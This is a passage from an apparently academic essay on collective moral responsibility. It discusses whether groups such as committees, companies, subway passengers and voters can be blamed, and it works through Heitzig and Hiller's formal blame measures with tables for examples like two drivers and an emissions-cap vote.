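The dilemma is a weaker reason to think that sometimes no individual can be blamed. Braham and van Hees replied that each of the three workers could have voted no on every question. Duijf and Van De Putte, in *The problem of no hands*, find that the procedure in the dilemma leaves no voids (outcomes for which no member can be blamed) if members may vote against their own beliefs. The same holds for every rule under which changing a no to a yes can never turn approval into rejection. Under such a rule, someone who opposes a plan can safely vote no on every question.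 Other rules can produce voids. For example, if a committee approved a plan whenever two questions got the same answer, an opponent who didn't know how the others would vote would have no safe vote.

### What makes a group fit for blame

Having beliefs and goals is not enough for blame, since many animals have both. In *Group Agency*, as Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, reports, List and Pettit hold a group morally responsible when it meets three conditions:

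- It faces a choice that involves the possibility of doing something good or bad, right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the options morally.
- It has the control that it needs to choose between them.

Piovarchy gives the example of Volkswagen's violation of emissions laws. The company understood how the extra emissions would harm other people, and it could have obeyed the law. List similarly defends the condition about control by pointing out that a company may have had a safer option, which its board may even have discussed and rejected. The pedestrians in the stampede, by contrast, probably meet none of the conditions.

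The company's blame does not automatically pass to its members. List compares a company's members to the parts of a person's brain, which contribute to everything the person does but are not the agents of those actions. Members can still be to blame for their own roles, whether they carried out a decision as managers, authorised it as directors or shareholders, or designed the organisation.

The view's implications for the three voters are less clear. If they are a permanent committee that has to stand by its decisions, the committee chose U and may be to blame for it. If they are strangers who meet only at the polling station, a single majority vote produces a result but hardly gives the group beliefs and goals. Either way, voters 1 and 2 do not form an agent together. So on this view, R has a value for each voter and perhaps for all three together, but not for any pair. Heitzig and Hiller's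 measures, by contrast, give every pair a value.

The philosopher Peter French defended corporate responsibility in 1979 and developed the idea in a 1984 book, which includes a chapter called "Crowds and Corporations". He divides groups into aggregates, such as lynch mobs, and conglomerates, such as companies. A company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart showing who has authority over what and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's own. This structure lets the company have intentions that are not simply those of one of its managers. A lynch mob has no such structure, so only its members can be blamed.

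Raymond Pfeiffer objects that organised and unorganised groups differ only in degree, and that deciding which kind a group is takes a further practical judgement. A mob may have a leader and a plan, and a small firm may have no written rules. This is awkward for a theory on which only organised groups can be to blame, because slightly more organisation could then turn a group that deserves no blame into one that deserves a great deal. List and Pettit's conditions are more informative than a chart of authority because they explain why organisation matters, but they do not specify how much understanding or control is enough.

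Piovarchy also discusses an objection from the philosopher Thompson that even well-organised groups are the wrong target for blame. When we blame someone, we want them to feel guilt and to care about the people they wronged. A group can believe that it broke a rule and can apologise, but Thompson argues that it cannot care about a person. One could reply that a company shows a kind of care when it buys safety equipment for its workers at the expense of profit. Whether that is enough depends on how much blaming someone involves demanding that they feel something. List recommends fines and restrictions on a company's licence, which do not require the company to feel anything.

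### Strangers in a subway car

In 1970 Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. She imagined a few passengers in a subway car who watch one person strangle another. They do not know each other and have no procedure for making decisions, but they could act together in time to stop the attack. Held concluded that the collection is responsible for failing to act as a group. She added that when it is unclear what should be done, strangers may be responsible for failing to decide on an action. Blomberg and Petersson (2020), in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, agree that the passengers seem to have an obligation as a group, even if nobody could help by intervening alone.

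Held therefore denies that only organised groups can be responsible, though she agrees that organisation makes a difference. She thinks that if a random collection is responsible, so is every member, perhaps in very different proportions. The same does not follow for an organised group, because a description of the group must include its method of deciding as well as its members. Defenders of the organised-group view can accept most of this and say that "the passengers are to blame" is short for "each passenger is to blame".

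Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, describes a case in which this translation fails. The attacker is stronger than any one passenger, but two could stop him. One passenger calls the police and begs the others to help her, but they all look away. The victim suffers more injuries before the police arrive at the next station. The passengers failed to act together. The woman who called the police belongs to the collection that failed, because the others should have acted with her, but she did nothing wrong. So if the collection is to blame, not every member is.

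It is also hard to say what each passenger failed to do. Nobody was strong enough to subdue the attacker alone, and nobody had a duty to take him on alone. Each could have tried to gather a group, but not doing so is a failure of each individual, and Held wanted to explain the failure of the collection.

Schmid also discusses a more extreme example by Sara Rachel Chant. Three gunmen hold each other at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. The child would live if all three gave up the last water in their flasks, but anyone who lowers his gun may get himself or the others shot. Chant concludes that no individual is responsible for the death but the three together are, even though they are not a collective agent. According to Schmid, strangers can be collectively responsible if they are jointly aware of what they should be doing as something for "us" to do. This condition is weaker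 than requiring a decision procedure, but it still excludes people who do not know that the others exist.

### A duty that neither person has alone

In *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) approach the question through duty, on the grounds that a group can be to blame only if it failed to do something it ought to have done. In one of their examples, Angela and Bob can save a drowning man if both swim out to him or both use a motor dinghy, but he drowns if they do different things.

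| | Bob swims | Bob uses the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Angela swims | he lives | he drowns |
| Angela uses the boat | he drowns | he lives |

In the model, one action beats another if it turns out at least as well whatever everyone else does, and better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no other action beats it. An individual or a group ought to bring about whatever every one of its optimal actions guarantees.

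Neither of Angela's options beats the other, so both are optimal, and neither guarantees that the man lives. She therefore has no individual obligation to save him, and nor does Bob. But the pair has two optimal joint actions, both swimming or both using the boat, and each guarantees that he lives. The pair therefore has an obligation that neither person has. (The two drivers face the same pattern of outcomes.)

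An individual can also have an obligation that the group lacks. Suppose Angela could save the man on her own by swimming, and Bob could save him on his own by using the boat. If Angela considers only her own options, she ought to swim. But the pair is not obliged to have Angela swim, because it is just as good if Bob goes and she stays on the beach.

Tamminga and Hindriks conclude that one cannot translate collective obligations into individual ones. *An impossibility result on methodological individualism* (Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte, 2021) later supported this conclusion by proving that a standard logic of individuals' actions, abilities and obligations cannot express the statement that a group of two or more did something permissible as a group.

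None of this shows that groups must be organised, since Tamminga and Hindriks count any random collection as a group. Organisation matters when they ask what each member has to do. If Angela and Bob adopt a plan that both will swim, Angela has what Tamminga and Hindriks call a member obligation to swim. But some plans are bad. Suppose Angela and Bob agree that they will either both swim or both use the boat, but don't agree which. If Angela swims and Bob takes the boat, each has done something the plan allows, but the man drowns. A good plan rules this out because any combination of the individual actions it allows is an optimal group action. If a group has adopted a good plan and still fails in its obligation, at least one member did not do their part.

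Another version of the example raises a problem with assessing every possible group. Angela and Bob can save the man by swimming, and Bob and Charlotte can save him by using the boat, which only Charlotte can operate. Angela and Bob therefore ought to swim, while Bob and Charlotte ought to use the boat instead. Because Bob belongs to both pairs, one of them fails in its obligation whatever he does, even if the man lives. If only groups with an adopted plan had obligations, Bob would face this conflict only if he had joined two plans, and he could fairly be asked why he did. But then it would be hard to say what the three owed the drowning man before they had agreed on anything.

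### When people cannot tell what their partners will do

A group whose members mean well by it can fail without anyone being at fault. In what philosophers and economists call team reasoning, each member asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" and then does their part in the best joint action. Members who reason this way can still fail because of two kinds of uncertainty.

Some mistakes are about the world outside the group. For example, two professors can give a good candidate tenure only if both vote yes. One thinks the candidate's research is excellent, but the other wrongly thinks it is poor, and the candidate loses the job. The mistaken professor is to blame if they barely read the file. If the mistake was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame.

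Members can also be uncertain about each other. In an example from the economist Robert Sugden, a footballer must pass to a teammate, who can run left or right. Either side is equally good if both choose it, and they have no time to talk. She passes left because she expects him to run left, and he runs right because he expects her to pass right. Each can ask why the other didn't foresee their choice. Neither had a better reason for their expectation, so nothing shows which of them was at fault. If the team is to blame for the missed goal, the case is a void.

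If the players had made an agreement before the match, or had a known habit of going right, one could blame whoever departed from it. But the example doesn't show that the team is to blame. Someone who thinks that two people count as one agent only if they have an agreed way of choosing can say that, for this pass, they were just two unlucky players.

### The incentive to stay disorganised

If groups deserve blame only when they are organised, people who expect to do harm have a reason not to organise. Suppose the hundred fishermen belong to a cooperative that sets catches, and they dissolve it a year before they empty the lake. They catch the same fish with the same knowledge, but no organisation is left to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern's allowance for how hard it is to coordinate has a similar weakness.

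Held's discussion suggests a reply. She allows that all the members of a random collection may be responsible for failing to organise, even though none of them is responsible for failing to do what an organised group should have done. The fishermen had years to set up a new cooperative, while the subway passengers had a minute or two to organise, so the fishermen have much less excuse. The old cooperative was also an organised group when it decided to dissolve itself, so it could be to blame for that decision.

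But each fisherman can use the voters' excuse again by saying that nobody would have come if he had called a meeting. Braham and van Hees answer that he could at least have avoided being one of the people who did nothing. Schmid's passenger did avoid being one of them. Their answer makes the reply to the incentive objection fairly convincing, but the reply relies on a view about individuals in which organised groups play no part. The fishermen's wrong is then failing to call a meeting, which seems less serious than destroying a lake, so staying disorganised may still reduce the blame even if it does not remove it.

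Organised groups can avoid meeting List and Pettit's conditions for blame in a similar way. Piovarchy imagines a company that clears rainforest and poisons the groundwater, and whose founding rules forbid it to count environmental harm as a reason for anything. Because of these rules, it could not have decided otherwise, so it seems to fail the control condition and perhaps also the judgement condition. Piovarchy doubts that the villagers whose water it poisoned would, or should, stop blaming it when they learn about the rules. List and Pettit recognise that such groups are possible but think they are unlikely in practice.

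Piovarchy argues against tracing the blame back to the founders who wrote the rules, because the villagers blame the company for the poison, which is different from blaming somebody for a clause in its constitution. He instead drops the requirement that the company could have done better. On his account, an agent deserves blame when its actions reflect an objectionable judgement, in this case that poisoning people's water is no reason to stop. This closes the loophole for companies, but it does not help with the fishermen, who have no collective judgement to object to.

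List would instead prevent the problem by licensing. Powerful organisations in high-stakes fields would get a charter or licence only if they showed that their procedures made them fit to be held responsible. If the ferry company could not have met that standard, it should never have been allowed to run ferries. This rule would give companies a reason to become responsible agents, but it could not apply to the passengers in the subway car, who need no licence to be there.

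## Whether it matters how the group is made up

Under independence of group composition, a group would be just as much to blame if one member had made another member's moves as well as her own and everything else had gone the same way.

Three of the four views either reject this condition or fall outside it. Dividing blame by head count violates it, since splitting the supplier's job in the poisoning between two people raised the suppliers' combined share. On the organised-group view, it matters a great deal who makes the moves, because one person who steers two cars is a single agent, but two strangers who steer one each are not. The condition doesn't apply to Braham and van Hees's view, because they assign no numbers to groups.

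Heitzig and Hiller's five measures all meet the condition, because the formulas depend on which decision nodes belong to the group, not on which member owns each node. Moving a node from one member to another therefore cannot change the result. Heitzig and Hiller use the condition to justify treating a group as a single agent, but there are two ways to do that, and they can give different amounts of blame.

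### Relabelling and merging

Relabelling assigns all of a group's moves to a single agent and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged, including the information sets. In the case of the two drivers, one agent now steers the first car and then the second. Because the second driver could not see which way the first car had gone, the single agent has forgotten which way it steered the first car by the time it steers the second.

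Merging replaces the separate moves with one joint choice. The agent picks one of four options at the start (left and left, left and right, right and left, or right and right), so there is no later point at which it could have forgotten anything.

Independence of group composition, as Heitzig and Hiller state it, is about relabelling. When they apply their measures to elections, however, they merge.

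Game theorists already call the relabelled agent a player with imperfect recall. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study games between two teams whose members cannot communicate during play. They turn each team into one player, a coordinator, by erasing the labels that show which member moves where, while keeping every information set. They do this because the usual test of stability checks only whether a member could gain by changing plans alone, so it does not cover cases where two teammates could gain by changing together. Once the team is a single player, that joint change is one player's change of plan, and the test covers it.

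*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) gives an example similar to the two drivers. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails after a die is rolled, and neither sees the die or the other's choice. They win by matching if the number is even and by differing if it is odd. A single player choosing for both knows, when making Bob's choice, that it has already made Alice's, but not what it chose. With a three-sided die numbered 0 to 2, this player's best strategy is to match every time, which wins two times in three.

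The forgetful player can match every time because it can decide on heads for both coins before the game starts. It forgets its move but not its plan, and from the plan it can work out what the move must have been. This is why game theorists can often ignore this kind of forgetting. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) treats it as safe to assume that teammates see one another's hidden moves. (Hidden information, such as a card that only one teammate has seen, is harder to deal with, because no plan reveals it.)

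The relabelled and merged versions of the drivers' case are even the same game by the standard that Carminati and colleagues use. This standard treats two games as equivalent if each player's plans in one can be paired off with plans in the other so that matching combinations give the same results. The relabelled agent's four plans lead to the same four outcomes as the merged agent's four options. A measure that depended only on plans and their results would therefore give both agents the same blame. Some of Heitzig and Hiller's measures give them different blame because they assess each decision separately, at the point where the agent makes it.

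### The two drivers, calculated both ways

Heitzig and Hiller do not work out this case for the pair, so the following numbers come from applying the definitions in their 2020 paper. The risk of an action is the largest amount, across all scenarios, by which it could worsen the best result the group can still achieve.

Take the relabelled pair first.

1. Before anyone moves, the agent can still make sure that the cars pass safely. The same is true after the first car has gone left, because the second can go left too. The first move therefore carries no risk, and the same holds for going right.
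2. When the agent steers the second car, the first may have gone either way. If it went right, going left turns an avoidable crash into a certain one, so going left has a risk of 1. Going right has a risk of 1 for the same reason.
3. The pair's total risk is 0 + 1 = 1 whatever the drivers do. The smallest risk available at the second move was also 1, so the pair's negligence is 0 whatever they do.

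If we merge the moves instead, the agent makes one choice and nothing outside the group is uncertain. A joint choice then has a risk of 1 if it leads to a crash and 0 if it leads to a safe pass. Since a choice without risk was available, negligence equals risk.

| Measure | Relabelled, safe pass | Relabelled, crash | Merged, safe pass | Merged, crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
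| Guaranteed likelihood | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After merging, all five measures assign blame to the pair exactly when the cars crash. After relabelling, the risk measure assigns full blame to a pair that passed safely, and the negligence measure assigns none to a pair that crashed.

The worst-case measure also changes. Before the first move, the relabelled agent has a plan that rules out a crash. Once the first car has moved, the agent no longer knows which way it went, so either move raises the worst case from 0 to 1. According to Heitzig and Hiller's table of conditions, every group can always avoid blame under this measure, but the relabelled pair cannot.

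Hiller and colleagues published a table of values for a driver as a member of the pair, with 0 for guaranteed likelihood, risk and negligence. They note that the values are the same for both drivers, but their appendix includes calculations only for the first. On the 2020 definitions, the second driver's risk as a member of the pair is 1 whichever way she turns, and her guaranteed-likelihood value is 1 if the cars crash, so only the 0 for negligence is correct for both drivers.

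The relabelled numbers would fit an odd agent: one person who steered both cars by remote control and forgot her first move before making the second. We would want to know why she forgot and why she had no plan, but these questions make no sense for two strangers, who never shared a memory or a plan. Relabelling correctly treats the second driver as not knowing where the first car was going. Merging accounts for the safe option that the two drivers had together, but it assumes that somebody was in a position to choose it.

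### Three hidden votes in a row

The result is similar for the three voters. They vote in turn, none of them can see the earlier votes, and all three choose U. The following numbers are again calculations from the 2020 definitions.

If we relabel all three voters as one forgetful agent, voting for U on the first ballot carries no risk, since the agent can still elect A with the other two. Voting for U on the second has a risk of 1, because the first vote may have been for U, and another vote for U would then decide the election. Voting for U on the third also has a risk of 1, because the first two votes may have been split. The total is 2, and the negligence measure gives the same total because a vote for A never carries any risk. If we merge the three ballots into one choice, both measures give 1.

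The two methods also disagree about three of the other seven ways in which the three could have voted:

| Votes in order | Winner | Risk and negligence, relabelled | Risk and negligence, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, U, U | U | 2 | 1 |
| A, U, U | U | 2 | 1 |
| U, U, A | U | 1 | 1 |
| U, A, U | U | 1 | 1 |
| U, A, A | A | 0 | 0 |
| A, U, A | A | 1 | 0 |
| A, A, U | A | 1 | 0 |
| A, A, A | A | 0 | 0 |

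In the relabelled column, a single outvoted ballot for U adds nothing to the group's score if it comes first in the tree and a full point if it comes second or third. But the voters cannot see each other's ballots, so the order should not matter. Heitzig and Hiller say an advantage of the risk and negligence measures is that they do not depend on who comes first. That is true for a single voter, who gets 1 for choosing U in any position, but not for a relabelled group.

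Hiller and colleagues prefer a way of combining the numbers for single decisions that never goes above 1. It would turn each 2 in the table into a 1, but the outvoted ballots would still get 1 in two positions and 0 in the other. The worst-case measure is even less plausible here. It gives the relabelled trio 1 even if all three vote for A, because after two votes the forgetful agent cannot rule out that both were for U.

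### When two decisions do not count as one

Forgetting accounts for the whole gap when we assess the group that includes everyone. If each voter could see the earlier votes, the relabelled trio would forget nothing. After three votes for U, only the second vote would carry any risk, because the third could no longer change anything. The total would be 1, as with merging.

But a gap can remain when there are outsiders, even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose we assess voters 1 and 2 as a pair. Voter 2 sees voter 1's vote, both choose U, and voter 3 is an outsider who sees nothing.

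- Voter 1's vote for U does damage if voter 3 also votes U, since those two votes are then enough. The risk is 1.
- Voter 2's vote for U does damage if voter 3 votes A, since voter 2 could then have elected A. The risk is 1.

The relabelled pair has a total risk of 2, even though voter 3 cannot vote both ways. The risk measure uses the most damaging scenario for each decision separately, so it can count harm from two scenarios that cannot both happen. For a merged choice, it uses one scenario at a time, and the risk is 1.

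Heitzig and Hiller's condition on nested decisions would rule this out. It requires that two successive decisions by one fully informed agent can count as a single decision, and the risk and negligence measures both fail it. Heitzig and Hiller are not sure that this is a fault. In one of their examples, a former lifeguard sees a stranger having a heart attack. He can help at once, which is certain to save her, or hesitate and then decide again, when help may come too late. If he hesitates and then walks on, his risk is 2, but it would be 1 if we counted the two decisions as one. They suggest that he may deserve the higher number because he failed twice. This defence works less well for the pair of voters, because each had only one vote and so neither failed twice.

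The condition would not justify merging hidden votes in any case, because it applies only where the agent knows exactly where it is in the tree. The worst-case measure meets the condition but gives different numbers for the relabelled and merged drivers. Heitzig and Hiller's results for groups of voters therefore rest on the extra assumption that an observer may assess a group's ballots as one joint choice. This assumption is reasonable, but it does not follow from the conditions they say their measures meet.

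### What no measure can do

Two impossibility results from Hiller and colleagues are also based on the drivers' case. One, mentioned earlier in connection with voids, is that no formula for single decisions can meet three conditions at once. The formula would have to give an action the same number in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart (knowledge symmetry), give 0 to an action that guarantees a good outcome when every alternative guarantees a bad one (avoidance), and give 1 in the opposite case (full contribution).

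Any two of the conditions can be met together. The guaranteed-likelihood measure violates knowledge symmetry, the risk measure violates avoidance, and the negligence measure violates full contribution. Hiller and colleagues also consider weaker versions of avoidance and full contribution, which apply only if the action has the same effect at every point the agent thinks possible. The risk and negligence measures meet both weaker versions, which do not assign a value to either driver.

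The other result concerns a group's total blame for an outcome and has two parts. First, no measure can satisfy knowledge symmetry and full contribution and also guarantee every group a way to avoid blame. If the cars crash, the second driver must get a blame of 1. By knowledge symmetry, she must also get 1 for the same turn when it leads to a safe pass. Both of her options therefore get 1, so she cannot avoid blame.

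The second part is that no measure can combine knowledge symmetry, no voids and no unavoidable blame. This part matters more here because it covers groups as well as individuals, but its published proof has two gaps. First, the proof uses a different tree, in which an agent can warm the planet without knowing whether an ice age is coming, but the condition on voids applies only to trees without an unknown state of nature like this one. Second, the proof relies on the symmetry between the agent's two options, which the theorem does not list as a condition.

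We can close both gaps by going back to the two drivers and also requiring that swapping left and right throughout doesn't change anyone's blame.

1. Swapping left and right leaves the situation as it was, so the first driver's two options must get the same number.
2. The second driver's two options must also get the same number, because she cannot tell which of the mirror-image situations she is in.
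3. A group's total is built up from these numbers, so it is the same for all four outcomes. This holds for each driver alone and for the pair.
4. Every group must have some way to end up with 0. Its total is therefore 0 for every outcome, including a crash, and nobody is responsible.

One of two ways around this result is to give up the symmetry between left and right, as a traffic rule does. If everyone has to keep right, a measure can assign blame only for going left. Each driver can then avoid blame, and after any crash exactly one of them has gone left.

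The other way is to merge the group's members into one agent. Step 3 assumes that a group's blame comes from its members' separate decisions. If the pair instead makes one joint choice, a measure can assign 1 to the choices that lead to a crash and 0 to the others. The negligence measure does this, and it meets all three conditions in the drivers' case when the pair is treated as one agent.

This also explains why Heitzig and Hiller's table and discussion conflict on whether the negligence measure always finds some responsible group. The drivers' tree contains no chance and no unknowns, and after a crash the measure gives 0 to each driver and to the relabelled pair. The table's "no" is therefore right for relabelled groups, while the discussion is right for merged ones. The table also has "no" for the worst-case measure, but the drivers' case does not support that entry, because that measure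 gives the pair 1 after a crash, whether relabelled or merged.

### Which joint changes should count

Merging compares what a group did with what it would have done under a different joint plan. Whether this comparison is fair depends on which plans count as open to the group. Game theorists face a similar question when they decide which group deviations can make an arrangement unstable, and they have given several answers.

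In Aumann's strong equilibrium, any group may deviate in any way that benefits every member. Theories of responsibility have good reason to drop the benefit requirement. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) discusses an old puzzle in which one enemy poisons the water in a traveller's canteen and another later empties it. The traveller dies of thirst in the desert. Neither enemy alone could have ensured that he lived, but together they could have, so the pair is responsible on the paper's account. If only deviations that benefited both enemies counted, the pair would not be responsible, because both wanted him dead.

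In 1987, B. Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a narrower test called coalition-proof equilibrium. A group's deviation counts only if no smaller group within it would gain from a further deviation that would itself last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both prisoners would gain by switching together from confessing to silence. But each would then do better by confessing, so the switch doesn't count and mutual confession is coalition-proof.

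This would be a bad test of blame, though it makes sense for predicting what people will do, since agreements that nobody would keep rarely last. If the hundred fishermen had all agreed to hold back, any one of them could have gained by overfishing without killing the stock. The agreement might well have collapsed, and under this test the fishermen would have had no way to save the fish. They would be excused because each of them was too greedy to keep a promise. Greed should not count as an excuse, at least for people who could have kept the promise.

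A more promising restriction is based on what the members know. Yazdanpanah and colleagues count a group as responsible if the harm occurred, the group earlier had a strategy that would have prevented it, and no smaller group within it had such a strategy. The strategy must have each member act the same way in situations that member cannot tell apart.

In their main example, four leaders, N, E, W and S, have access to a king's cup of wine. N has 1 gram of a poison and E has 3. W has 3 grams of a second drug and S has 5. One gram of either substance cancels one gram of the other, and 4 grams of either left over will kill. N and E act first, without seeing each other's moves. W and S then act, also without seeing each other's moves or knowing what is in the cup. All four add their doses, which leaves 4 grams of the second drug, and the king dies.

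No leader could have saved him alone, but four groups could have, and these groups are responsible. W and S could have saved him if W had added his dose and S had not, since the cup would then have been safe whatever N and E had done. N and S could have saved him by both withholding their doses, and so could E and S. N, E and W could have saved him without S if E had added his dose and N and W had not.

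The definition requires a strategy that would have worked from the situation the group was actually in, but the group need not have known that it would work. Suppose the second driver moves after the first and cannot see which way he went. He went left, so "go left" would have prevented the crash. The definition permits this strategy because it prescribes the same action in both situations she thinks possible. By this definition, the second driver alone is responsible for the crash, although she could only have avoided it by luck. If the model has the two drivers move at the same time, only the pair is responsible.

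A stricter version would require the strategy to work from every situation the group could not rule out. Under this version, the second driver has no such strategy, but the pair has one at the start, before either car has moved. So do W and S in the case of the king. For the drivers, this version gives the same answer as merging, and the answer does not depend on who moves first.

But even the stricter version leaves out part of the drivers' problem. The pair has two safe plans: both choose left, or both choose right. Each driver can know that both plans are safe without knowing which one the other is following. The teams that Carminati and colleagues study do not have this problem because they can talk before the game starts.

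In one of their examples, a player sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and sends a public signal to a teammate and an opponent. The team wins if the teammate guesses the bit correctly and the opponent does not. If the teammates cannot coordinate, they can guarantee a win only a quarter of the time. If they flip a coin together beforehand and keep the result secret, they can use it to decide whether the signal will be true or false, and they win half the time. The teammates have the same moves in both cases, and the only difference is what they could arrange in advance.

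The merged numbers therefore suit drivers who had a radio or a rule of the road better than strangers who had neither. Friedenberg and Halpern allow for cases in between by reducing the group's blame according to how hard it was to coordinate. The pair's blame for a crash is close to 1 if a short call would have settled which way to turn, and 0 if the drivers could not have reached each other in time.

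## Whether a larger group can be less to blame

Merging a group's moves into one choice can also make the group less to blame than one of its own members. Many theories rule this out by requiring group size monotonicity, the condition that adding members never lowers a group's responsibility. Only two of Heitzig and Hiller's five measures, strict causation and guaranteed likelihood, meet this condition.

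### The argument from ability

Friedenberg and Halpern require monotonicity on the grounds that a larger group can do whatever a smaller group inside it can do. If the smaller group is to blame because it could have prevented a harm, the larger group could have prevented it too.

*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) builds a logic on this idea. It starts from a California case in which a four-year-old boy accidentally shot and killed his two-year-old cousin, and the police arrested the girl's grandfather for child endangerment. The grandfather had done nothing that made her death certain, but he could have prevented it by locking up the gun. The paper defines a group as to blame for an outcome if the outcome happened and the members had a joint action that would have prevented it, whatever everyone else did.

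Under this definition, a group that is to blame remains so when members are added (monotonicity), because the original members' joint action still rules out the outcome whatever the added members do. If three voters all choose the harmful option U, no single voter is to blame, but each pair is, and so is the group of three.

Naumov and Tao also have a rule of joint responsibility for groups with no member in common. Suppose one guard could have kept a thief out of the front door of a warehouse and another could have kept him out of the back, and together they could have guarded both doors. If the thief gets in by either door, the pair is to blame for the break-in under this rule, although neither guard could have prevented it alone. The groups must not overlap, because someone who belonged to both might have to guard two doors at once.

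The pair is to blame even if the thief came in at the front and the guard at the back had locked her door, because the definition depends only on what the members could have done. A group to blame for an outcome in one course of events is therefore to blame in every course of events where that outcome occurs, which Naumov and Tao call fairness. If voters 1 and 2 choose U and voter 3 chooses the acceptable option A, then voters 1 and 3 are to blame as a pair, because they could both have voted A. Naumov and Tao think this fits ordinary speech. They mention a headline about millennials being blamed for the decline of American cheese, which does not imply that no millennial likes the cheese.

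The argument from ability therefore works well for a harm that has happened, because the harm is the same for every group and groups differ only in what they could have done about it. But the argument doesn't carry over to measures of blame based on the risks a group took. Under these measures, members' moves count as settled and outsiders' moves as unknown, so the risks a group took depend on who is in it.

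### One vote for the harmful option

Suppose voter 1 chooses U and voters 2 and 3 choose A, so A wins by two to one. Heitzig and Hiller give a formula for the risk score in a majority vote between two options with an odd number of voters, N. For a group of m members, u of whom voted for U:

R3 = 1 if u > max(m − N/2, 0), and R3 = 0 otherwise.

The negligence score is the same. With three voters, N/2 is 1.5.

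| Group | m | u | max(m − 1.5, 0) | Risk and negligence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 1 and one other | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Voter 1 took the risk that the other two would split. Voters 1 and 2 together took the risk that voter 3 would choose U. But all three together took no risk, because there were no other voters and one vote for U with two for A elects A. Strict causation and guaranteed likelihood give 0 to every group in this election.

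This vote also shows why Friedenberg and Halpern need monotonicity to divide a group's blame. If we divide the risk scores with the Shapley value, voter 1's share is 2/3 and the other two voters get −1/3 each, for a total of 0. Voters 2 and 3 did not know how voter 1 had voted, which counts against reading their negative shares as credit for making her vote harmless.

In a two-option majority vote, a larger group can score less than a smaller group inside it only if U loses:

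1. Suppose the smaller group scores 1 and the larger group scores 0. The smaller group must contain a vote for U, so the larger group does too.
2. By the formula, a group that contains a vote for U scores 0 only if u ≤ m − N/2. This is the same as m − u ≥ N/2.
3. The number m − u counts the members who voted for A. Since N is odd, they are more than half of all voters, so A won.

If U wins, every group with at least one U voter scores 1, and monotonicity holds. The worst-case measure also violates monotonicity only when U loses, for the same reason. Someone who cares only about blame for harm that has happened might therefore see no problem.

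But a second round of voting brings the problem back. Heitzig and Hiller consider a vote between U and an amended version, A, followed, if U wins, by a vote between U and another acceptable option, B. Suppose all three voters choose U both times. Each voter has a risk score of 2, because her vote might have decided either round. The three together score only 1, half as much as each member, because they could still have chosen B after the first round. This failure disappears if we combine the numbers for single decisions in the way Hiller and colleagues prefer, which never gives more than 1, but the failure in the split vote remains.

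### Five countries vote on an emissions cap

Monotonicity can also fail in a single round when the outcome is a matter of degree. Heitzig and Hiller describe countries voting on a global cap on greenhouse gas emissions, an example inspired by the economist Martin Weitzman's idea of a World Climate Assembly. Each country proposes a cap, and the median proposal takes effect. A higher cap makes it more likely that some part of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, will pass a tipping point.

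Suppose five countries each propose a cap, and the tipping probabilities under these caps are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The world adopts the middle cap, so the probability of tipping is 0.2.

A group's risk score is the tipping probability of the kth-lowest of its members' proposals, where k is the smaller of m and (N + 1)/2. With five countries, (N + 1)/2 is 3. The table starts with the most reckless country and adds the next most reckless each time. The negligence score again equals the risk score.

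| Proposals in the group | k | Risk and negligence | Worst case | Guaranteed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

We can check the risk scores by finding the most damaging scenario for each group. In the worst case for the most reckless country alone, two of the others propose a perfectly safe cap and two propose a disastrous one. Its own proposal is then the median, so the probability of disaster is 0.9. If it had proposed a safe cap, the probability would have been 0. In the worst case for the two most reckless countries, one outsider proposes a safe cap and two propose disastrous ones, and the median is again 0.9. It is also 0.9 for the three most reckless, when both outsiders propose disastrous caps.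 A group of four faces only one outsider, who can raise the median to 0.5 at most. All five together face no outsiders, and they adopted a cap with a 0.2 probability of disaster when they could have adopted a safe one.

If we start with the most cautious country instead, the risk scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2. Both sequences end at 0.2, but the scores fall only when we start with the most reckless country.

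Unlike in the vote between U and A, a larger group can score lower here even if the harm occurs. The measure gives the same scores whether or not the ice sheet collapses, so even if it does, the most reckless country scores 0.9 and the whole world scores 0.2.

Each number makes sense by itself, since the country proposed a very dangerous cap and the world adopted a less dangerous one. But using a group's score to decide how to treat the group causes problems. The three most reckless countries could lower their bloc's score from 0.9 to 0.5 by admitting a more cautious fourth member, even if no country changed its proposal. An observer who published only bloc scores would make the reckless countries look better than they are.

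### Why monotonicity fails

Heitzig and Hiller explain the failure by noting that one member's action can make another member's dangerous action harmless. The second member could not count on this, so their measures blame that member but not the group. They write that it "seems difficult" to have monotonicity as well as blame for near misses. We can turn this difficulty into a proof by separating three demands:

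- Luck is no excuse: if someone's act could have done harm, and only other people's choices happened to make it harmless, that person deserves some blame.
- Safe control deserves no blame: a single agent who decided everything and secured a good outcome gets 0.
- A group counts as one agent: its score is the score of a single agent who made all of its moves.

Apply them to the split vote:

1. Voter 1 chose U without knowing how the others would vote. Luck is no excuse, so her score is above 0.
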